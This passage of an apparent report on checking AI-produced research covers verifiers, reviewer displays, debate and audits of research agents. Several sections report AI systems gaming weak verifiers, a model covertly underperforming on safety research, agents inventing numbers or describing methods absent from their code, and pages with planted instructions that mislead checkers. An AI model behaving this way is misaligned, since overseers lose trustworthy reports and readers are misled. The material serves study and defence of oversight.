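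| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker verifier, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The model's score on HealthBench, which neither the verifier nor the panel graded, peaked partway through the medical training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger verifier, the score was still rising when training ended. These runs used a model with 7 billion parameters, but versions with 14 and 32 billion showed the same pattern.

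The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size: accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a related idea or a match on the general topic. Similar mistakes appear in source checks, where verifiers accept partial support or a passage that is merely on the right subject. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. If an overseer trains with one verifier and audits with another, both may therefore accept the same kinds of bad claim.

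A better verifier can't make up for an incomplete checklist. Even when a model was trained with a stronger verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the checklist preferred the original model's. Those from the trained model were more complete, but less correct and less concise. A reward based only on whether sources support each claim would have a similar gap, since a writer model could earn it with a long list of safe, trivial claims.

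Developers can look for a warning sign that doesn't depend on any verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. When the model was trained with the weak verifier, this gap stopped closing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training verifier's scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes preventing the problem by leaving out a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template.

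### Planted sources and hostile text

People outside the developer's control can also influence a verdict by publishing pages for AI systems to find. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage this does, using 638 claims about subjects such as politics, medicine and history. For each claim, a model read three documents and chose one of six verdicts, from true to false or uncertain. The researchers replaced zero to three of the documents with hostile ones of four kinds.

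They tested four ways of using the model, none designed to defend against planted documents. The table shows the share of verdicts that were exactly correct with GPT-5.4. Each figure is the average of the published scores for the four kinds of hostile document.

| Method | No hostile documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 50.2% | 40.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
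| Arguments for and against, then a verdict | 51.7% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| Checking fact by fact | 49.2% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Assessing the evidence in stages | 53.9% | 41.4% | 32.8% | 17.8% |

Accuracy is low even without hostile documents because "mostly true" counts as wrong when the answer is "true". The staged method's score also fell sharply when near misses got partial credit, from 84.7 out of 100 with clean documents to about 75 with one hostile document and about 44 with three.

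Splitting a claim into facts gave no protection, because the model then checked each fact against the same hostile documents. Arguing both sides made GPT-5.4 much easier to mislead, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash the method's score fell only from 49.8% to 40.9% when one document was hostile. An overseer therefore can't assume that a method that resists hostile documents with one model will do so with another.

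The staged method's advantage comes almost entirely from one kind of attack, in which a document contains instructions to the model. When two of the three documents contained such instructions, the staged method scored 53.3%, close to its normal level, while a single reading scored 7.5%. This is probably because the staged method separates the raw documents from the final decision. Against the three kinds of attack that rely on false content, again with two hostile documents, it did slightly worse than a single reading, averaging about 26% compared with about 30%.

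False content is even harder for a pure source check to catch. If a planted page states that phosphate bans have no effect on algae, a verifier that checks only whether the page supports that claim should answer yes. GPE asked whether the claim was true, so a model could reject a page that conflicted with other documents or with its own knowledge. A rule against outside knowledge keeps a verifier from passing claims that the source doesn't address, but it also removes that protection. The overseer has to check separately whether the source is reliable.

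A checker's verdict can depend on the wording of a claim as well as on the evidence. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewording claims cut the accuracy of one class of search-based checkers from 78.7% to 53.7%.

### Whether the verifier does the job

A verifier that is able to find an error may not do the work needed to find it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

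Neither company tested citation checking, and the two results concern different models and tasks, but they show that an overseer can't assume a capable model is making a full effort. A verifier that read carelessly would still return verdicts in the right format, with plausible reasons. If the carelessness depended on the subject, a false-pass rate measured on history or finance would be little help in predicting the rate on a report on AI safety.

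### What the safeguards achieve

Using a verifier from another model family stops a model from judging its own text. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But using another family gives little protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. In Pavlíček and colleagues' multi-role procedure, using an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts more independent.

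Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between frontier models and small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of three frontier models scored 93.3%. A second check that uses a different kind of evidence may help more than another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for such checks and finds that they help mostly in a small share of cases, so an average measure of independence can miss their value.

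Fixed quotation checks provide a different kind of evidence. Software that compares a quotation with its source word for word doesn't share a language model's misreadings, and nothing written in the source can change how it makes the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to training, using fixed checks wherever it can and showing the judging model only the text it needs. But a model can still misread a genuine quotation. Software checked every quotation in Pavlíček and colleagues' procedure, and 19% to 23% of the definite verdicts were still wrong. Quotations from a planted page also pass the check, because they match the page exactly.

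To guard against planted pages, a checker can vet its sources by finding out who published each page, whether the publisher's own site carries the same text, and whether several pages copy one original. GPE doesn't measure vetting by itself, but its results suggest how much it could help. If vetting replaced one of two hostile documents with a genuine one, a single reading by GPT-5.4 would improve from about 24% to 41%, and removing both would bring it back to 50%. On average, the hostile documents that looked most like genuine sources did the most damage, so judging documents by appearance would miss many of them.

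Testing verifiers on known errors can measure the remaining risk if those errors are as subtle as the writer model's own mistakes. Mistakes that people have already found in the writer model's reports are a good source. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and judged model, and Hossain and colleagues use about 100 trusted examples to estimate how much judges' errors overlap. If two verifiers each miss 10 of 100 known errors independently, they would share about one miss, so six shared misses would be a clear warning that their errors overlap.

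During training, the overseer can have people read a sample of the claims that have recently begun to pass, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues. Developers can test whether such monitoring works by deliberately weakening a verifier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives verifiers known biases, so that researchers know what a detector should find.

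Planted errors are also the most practical test of the verifier's effort. The overseer can insert the same kinds of error into safety reports and other reports of similar difficulty, mix these reports with normal work so that the verifier can't easily recognise the test, and compare the false-pass rates. A small difference could be due to chance. The overseer needs about 200 planted errors in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-pass rate from 10% to 20%.

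## Deciding which claims a person sees, and what to show them

Human annotators check fifteen claims an hour, so a reviewer with two hours can check thirty of the 300 claims in a long report. The overseer has to decide which thirty to show the reviewer and what to show with each one. The aim is complementarity, meaning that the person and the verifier together are more accurate than either alone.

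Teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues in which this was true on average. The teams tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A good verifier is more accurate than many of the people who might review its work, so adding a person can easily make its verdicts less accurate.

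### Sending people the uncertain claims

One way to avoid this is to give people only the claims they judge more accurately than the verifier does. Jain and colleagues tested the idea on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers took their majority view as the correct answer. Unlike in a source check, any web page could count as evidence.

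The verifier, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged each sentence 50 times. Software discarded about a third of the attempts because they were badly formatted, then took the most common verdict among the rest. The verifier's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

Jain and colleagues also had 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, judge the sentences without AI help. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six ratings for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (The majority figure is given as 84.7% in an appendix, with no explanation of the difference.) The verifier alone was right 87.7% of the time. When people judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower in its place, the combined accuracy was 89.3%.

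The gain is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of claims that go to people, *h* the people's accuracy on those claims, and *v* the verifier's accuracy on the same claims. Overall accuracy then changes by

*q*(*h* − *v*)

Here *q* was 280/1,918, or 14.6%. People were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the verifier on 60.5%, so the gain was 14.6% of the 10.8-point difference, which is 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences. People's lower accuracy on the other sentences did not reduce this gain, because they were not asked about those.

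Of the verifier's roughly 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, and the other 125 were in sentences that no person saw. Even flawless reviewers would therefore have raised the combined accuracy only to 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This probably overstates the gain a little, although a range of cutoffs below 74% also gave some improvement.

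### A follow-up with almost no gain

Jain also directed a broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It drew 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, and more than 420 people from Prolific answered the same questions. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing experiment because the model got nearly everything in it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the cutoffs and tested the method on the other 952.

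The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the majority vote of the people was correct on 49.9%. Routing raised the combined accuracy to 69.3%, which is 0.4 points above the model alone, or about four questions.

Routing could have improved accuracy only slightly, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence didn't identify those questions either. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right on 37.7% and the people's majority on 35.2%, so *h* − *v* was negative. Its confidence was low mostly on questions that were hard for people too. On the deception datasets, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

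These results don't rule out a useful gain in source checking. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 points. It also asked members of the public to answer graduate-level science questions, on which experts would do better. FACTS Search, the dataset most like fact-checking, showed a gain of 1.6 points, the same as in the DeepMind study, though that amounts to three questions out of 180.

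The follow-up does show that an overseer can't assume people will do better wherever a verifier is unsure. The overseer needs to compare the two directly on a labelled sample. Sorting claims by type may also help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

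### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

In their next experiment, Jain and colleagues varied what people saw across ten groups of about 72 people, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unaided. The others saw various parts of the verifier's output: its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One of these groups saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

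The table gives the share of correct ratings on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups. The 45% isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures.

| Help on the screen | All 280 sentences | Verifier right | Verifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

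Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better than the unaided group. Quotations helped when the verifier was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the verifier was right, but also led people to accept wrong verdicts they would often have rejected on their own. This over-reliance occurred even though everyone had read warnings that the output could be misleading.

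If these rates held for other claims, people would judge claims more accurately with the verifier's reasoning and verdicts than with quotations alone once the verifier was right on more than about 74% of the claims they saw. Above about 76%, the verdict alone would be more accurate than a person who had read it. Asking a person and showing them the verdict would therefore make sense only between these two thresholds.

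In the remaining groups, search results without selected quotations made no difference to accuracy, and people who saw only those took the longest. A verdict alone caused no clear over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Si and colleagues observed in 2023 that showing people retrieved passages avoids over-reliance in ordinary fact-checking, and the DeepMind result extends this to cases where the verifier has low confidence.

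Jain and colleagues offered people in some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly in any of these groups, and people who saw the reasoning and verdicts were still misled when the verifier was wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's. But accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

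The same team also tried splitting each question into about nine smaller ones and giving people only those where the model's confidence was low. This seemed to help with search questions and long texts, though the samples were tiny. It failed on every deception question. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. A reviewer who sees only fragments of a sentence could similarly miss that the whole sentence is misleading.

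### What changes with practice

To measure the combined effect of routing and quotations, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, this time allowing people from earlier rounds to take part. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people judged the same uncertain sentences. But the 89.3% came from the first round, before anyone had practised, so practice may explain some of the two-point difference.

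A later round suggests that much of the difference came from practice. By then, a single unaided rating was right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% when people saw quotations, which is not a meaningful improvement. Showing people everything, including the verdicts and confidence, now lowered the accuracy of single ratings on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

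Asking several people about each sentence improved accuracy more than any choice of display. In the round that produced the 91.3%, a single rating of an uncertain sentence was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the majority verdict. At the observed pace of about fifteen ratings an hour, five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take around 100 hours. The ratings led to about 69 more correct verdicts than the verifier reached alone, or one for every hour and a half of work.

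### Passages or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to a source check. They had 162 people review answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that BM25, the word-matching program, ranked as most relevant. The third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

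| Help for the reviewer | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. If *A* is the share of all answers that people accepted and *C* the share they judged correctly, then with 30% of the answers wrong, the share of wrong answers they accepted is

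(*A* − *C* + 0.3)/0.6

For the group with explanations, *A* was 86.5% and *C* was 80.8%, which gives about 60%.

The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the group that saw explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers. An overseer who looked only at accuracy and speed might choose the explanations and let through three times as many errors as with the paragraphs. People who saw explanations also trusted the system that produced the answers more, although they didn't trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

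The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but they told participants that it was a different AI that would check the answer. The result is therefore better evidence about a writer model defending its own claims than about a neutral verifier, which would probably mislead people less.

Paragraphs may not be enough for some claims. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and those with paragraphs fell in between. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result is preliminary, but it makes sense because three paragraphs can easily leave out part of what a summary covers.

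Explanations may do less harm when people can also read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, its confidence in each, and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people followed the system. Across all groups, people followed 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. But every group saw the verdict, so the study doesn't show how well people would have judged the claims without it.

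The explanations did reduce how much people read. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Even with an explanation, people are much more likely to read evidence when it is on the same screen. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind a link to another site, only 10% to 28% of people followed the link.

Warren and colleagues removed publishers' names to avoid bias, and many participants complained. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and took statistics as a good sign. Showing reviewers who published a source would give them better evidence of its reliability.

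### A study in which help raised accuracy in every group

The evidence on showing people a model's answers is mixed. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 48 people judge 140 Chinese news claims and rumours. The participants had four levels of education, from elementary school to a master's degree. At each level, some worked alone, while others used either a search engine, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o with web search.

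The table shows accuracy on claims from after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model couldn't have remembered them. GPT-4o alone was right on 71% of them.

| Help | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Search engine | 72.3% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 76.7% | 79.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

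Help from the model raised accuracy at every level, and people using it did better than the model alone, so there was complementarity without routing. Results on the older claims were similar. However, each figure comes from only three people, and the unaided group couldn't look anything up. Comparing GPT-4o with the search engine is fairer, and those differences were mostly small and sometimes favoured the search engine.

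These results don't rule out over-reliance. An assistant that is usually right can raise people's average accuracy while misleading them when it is wrong, and Guo and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for the claims that GPT-4o got wrong. In the DeepMind study too, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts scored slightly higher overall than the unaided group.

### When research strengthens a wrong belief

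A reviewer who already knows the verdict may look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia and colleagues studied this tendency, called confirmation bias, using two-choice questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. A language model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a model. They were right 71% of the time and would have done better by accepting the model's original answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both choices, which gave no significant advantage overall. Reading the arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong, but that comparison was also unplanned.

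In the second experiment, people had much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate. Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. They seem to have treated any confirmed detail in its argument as support for its conclusion. In the second part of the experiment, a $15 bonus for most correct answers didn't prevent this. Having people record a guess before they saw GPT-4's answer didn't prevent it either, perhaps because they had no evidence yet and so little reason to stand by the guess. Jain and colleagues,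 however, cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants in the main experiment, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

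Recchia and colleagues also questioned a 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the data on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer otherwise. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't. That is less of a problem when checking claims against sources, because the reviewer can consult the passage.

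Hiding the verifier's verdict from reviewers may not be enough if they can guess it. If an overseer sends them only rejected claims, they will soon work out that the verifier rejected every claim they see. Mixing in some accepted claims would make the verdicts harder to guess.

The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), cautions that these null results apply to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

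### One critique or a full debate

A second model can also help by raising a specific objection for the reviewer to check. The best-known version is debate, in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides. Debate did well in some early experiments, but these compared it with a single adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than a frontier model arguing for its own answer did.

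People in the DeepMind study who saw arguments for opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, no better than the unaided group. They didn't over-rely on the verifier, but they gained nothing from it when it was right. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and many people may have stopped reading because the two outputs together were twice as long as any other display.

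A single short critique might work better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using language models as judges on programming tasks and visual puzzles whose answers software could check. In one condition, a stronger model answered and defended its answer. In the other, a second copy of that model also said whether it agreed and why. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no real difference in the other two. In the three pairs where the critic helped, a single critique worked as well as a full debate, and the two methods led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

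One of the programming tasks shows how a critique can help. The program had to build a tree of *n* connected points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total *s*. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1. The submitted program rejected only totals below *n*, so it failed to reject impossible totals from *n* to 2*n* − 2. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With one, the judge tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

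In a less successful pair, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero as a special case. Having a critic seems to have made this judge less careful. The share of its correct verdicts that it reached by checking for itself fell from 82% when it saw only the defence to 31% in a full debate and 16% with a single critique.

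Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the objection. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the judges weren't people. For a citation, a useful objection would be that source A gives the 40% fall only for Lake Orrin's northern basin, with the relevant sentence quoted. A reviewer could check that in seconds. Given only a general warning that the claim looks doubtful, the reviewer would have to trust the critic or check the claim from scratch.

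### A procedure for reviewing a report

The evidence for each step below varies, and most of it comes from tasks that only resemble citation checking.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. On a few hundred labelled claims, compare the reviewers' accuracy with the verifier's at each level of confidence. Send reviewers the kinds of claims on which they do better. | Mixed. Routing by confidence gained 1.6 points in the DeepMind study and 0.4 in the follow-up. |
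| 2. Add a random sample of claims that the verifier accepted with high confidence. | Over half of the verifier's errors in the DeepMind study were outside the uncertain group. Nobody in these studies tested the remedy. |
| 3. Show the claim, the passage and the publisher's name on one screen, with the full document within reach. For summaries and lists, start with the full document. | Good for showing passages. Preliminary for starting with the full document. Participants' comments support naming the publisher. |
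| 4. Hide the verifier's verdict, reasoning and confidence until the reviewer has read the passage and recorded a verdict. | Good for hiding the verdict and reasoning together. Mixed for having people decide first. Earlier research found that it can reduce over-reliance, but guesses made without evidence didn't prevent confirmation bias. |
| 5. If the reviewer and the verifier disagree, show one specific objection and have the reviewer find the words in the source that settle it. | From language models acting as judges, on code and puzzles. |
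| 6. For important claims, use the majority verdict of several people who work separately. | Good. It raised accuracy on uncertain sentences from 75% to 85%. |
| 7. Repeat the first step when the reviewers have gained experience or the verifier changes. | The DeepMind study found that practice removed the benefit of quotations. Nobody has tested how often to repeat the comparison. |

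## What a source check leaves unchecked in AI-produced research

Suppose a county council asks a research agent whether to ban phosphate detergents. The agent's report makes twelve claims. Ten are facts with one citation each, including the 40% fall in algae at Lake Orrin, and a verifier correctly passes all ten. The eleventh comes from the agent's own analysis of 60 lakes, which found 31% less summer algae where there was a ban. The twelfth is the conclusion that phosphate bans restore lakes.

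That conclusion is wrong, and the ten checks give no hint of it. The report has four faults:

- Source A is mistaken. The laboratory changed its instruments in the year of the ban, and the change accounts for most of the 40% fall.
- Two studies found that bans made no difference in shallow lakes, contrary to one that the report cites. The agent read one of the two and didn't cite it. Its search never found the other.
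- Each cited fact keeps its limits, such as one basin, one season or only shallow lakes, but the conclusion drops them all.
- The agent's script skipped lakes with incomplete records, most of which had not improved. The report says that the analysis covered all 60.

A source can support a false claim, so only other evidence, such as a second laboratory's measurements, would expose the instrument problem. Researchers have built partial checks for the other three faults.

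### Conclusions stronger than their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls the loss of such limits smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, is at least partly supported by some of that evidence, and as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. "Phosphate bans restore lakes" meets all three conditions.

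Their measure, SmoothScore, looks for evidence against a conclusion as well as for it, in every document the report cites:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping their stated confidence and limits.
2. One search goes through each cited document for support. Another looks for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. A model lists the aspects of the question that the documents address, such as cost or accuracy, and merges duplicates.
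4. It files each piece of evidence under an aspect, so that opposing findings appear together.
5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the claim is materially misleading.

One report concluded that generating images from tokens looked more promising than designs centred on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It cited a paper on a token-based model whose images people had preferred to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The second search found a table in the same paper where the token-based model scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. An ordinary source check could easily stop after confirming that people preferred the token-based model's images, and so miss the table.

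The table shows results for about 65 research questions, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

On three other sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions again scored 3 or above. Some conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report claimed that three ways of making a model cheaper to run would together keep even the largest models fast, but its sources had tested each method only separately. Other conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the experiment, or used words like "definitively proves".

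The rates may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the claims. Their scores matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them about as often. But that person gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The judge's strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemini and Sol.

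Part of the cause is that the agents barely read their sources. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets, typically under 600 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458. A snippet usually gives the main finding and leaves out the limits. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again, with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or with both. These are the shares of conclusions that still scored 3 or more:

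| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions roughly match what the judge rewards, so an overseer should check that the new conclusions aren't just vaguer. In the published example, the new version is more informative because it lists several ways the evidence supports for protecting what a model has learned, whereas the original allowed only one.

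An overseer can also give the collected evidence back to the writer model. On checklists written by experts, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0 when they revised their reports with the evidence, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without it. The wording of the request also affects smoothing, which was more pronounced when the agent had to say which of two approaches was more promising, because it then dropped qualifications to justify a choice. The council would do better to ask under what conditions bans have worked.

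SmoothScore checks only the documents that a report cites, so it can't detect either of the missing studies of shallow lakes. Such omissions are probably common. DeepTRACE, an audit that Singha Roy and colleagues cite, found that research agents tend to give one-sided answers to debated questions. If the agent's software logs every page it retrieves, a verifier can check the uncited pages for findings that conflict with the report. This would find the study that the agent read and left out, but the other study would turn up only in a separate search.

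### Numbers from the agent's own experiments

No web page can confirm the 31% figure, because the agent produced it. The evidence is in its code, data and logs.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs experiments, writes papers about them and checks each reported number against a record of its runs. During the experiments, software stores every result in a registry, sorted by experimental condition. The writer model can read the registry but can't change it. When the draft is finished, a program extracts its numbers and looks up each one under its condition. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the program rejects the paper. In less critical sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

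The developers ran the system on ten topics with and without this check. Three papers passed an automated quality score with the check, and five passed without it. Three of those five contained values that no run had produced. Ten topics is a small sample, but the result suggests that a quality score alone can favour papers with invented numbers.

A number can match its source and still be meaningless. In one paper, the system compared eight methods of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. A failure in the experiment gave every method a bias of zero, so there was nothing to compare, yet the paper passed the source check because the zeros were in the registry. When a person asked during the experiment whether the methods produced different results, the system fixed the problem. With guidance at a few such points, 7 of 8 valid papers were accepted, compared with 2 of 8 without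 guidance.

A reported number can also be real but come from the wrong run. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (*ScientistOne*, 2026) found a paper that reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. The higher score belonged to a variant from a side experiment. A check that ignored the experimental condition would have passed the reported score.

Meng and colleagues propose that every claim in a paper should lead back to evidence of the right kind. A citation needs a real work with matching content, a number needs a log entry, a description of a method needs the code that implements it, and a conclusion needs supporting claims. They audited 75 papers by five research systems, 15 from each, on five problems in computer systems:

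| System | Reported scores that reproduced | Programs that broke the task's rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
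| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

AutoResearchClaw did badly here despite its registry. Its failures to reproduce scores had mostly technical causes, such as missing helper files and random variation between runs. More seriously, the writer model described algorithms that the code didn't contain, because the stages that write the paper have no access to the program's logic. Matching numbers to runs can't detect that the text attributes them to the wrong method.

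The same team built ScientistOne and designed the audit, which may have favoured their system. The tasks also suited AI Scientist-v2 poorly, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or methods. People checked every flag for the first three tests and a sample of the verdicts on methods, but nobody measured how many problems the audit missed. It missed at least one program by DeepScientist, which inflated its score by rearranging values within the rows of a table. Only two of the five judging runs flagged the program, so the majority vote counted it as clean. An overseer could have a person review every paper that even one run flags.

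ScientistOne also checks its own drafts by comparing each number with the log line that the writer model cites as its source. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched, and most of the other 12 mismatches came from errors in extracting the numbers. But the check allows a difference of up to 5%, so a reported accuracy of 83% would match a logged 80%, and many papers claim smaller improvements than that. The check also passed vague praise such as "near-optimal", and a paper that described "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

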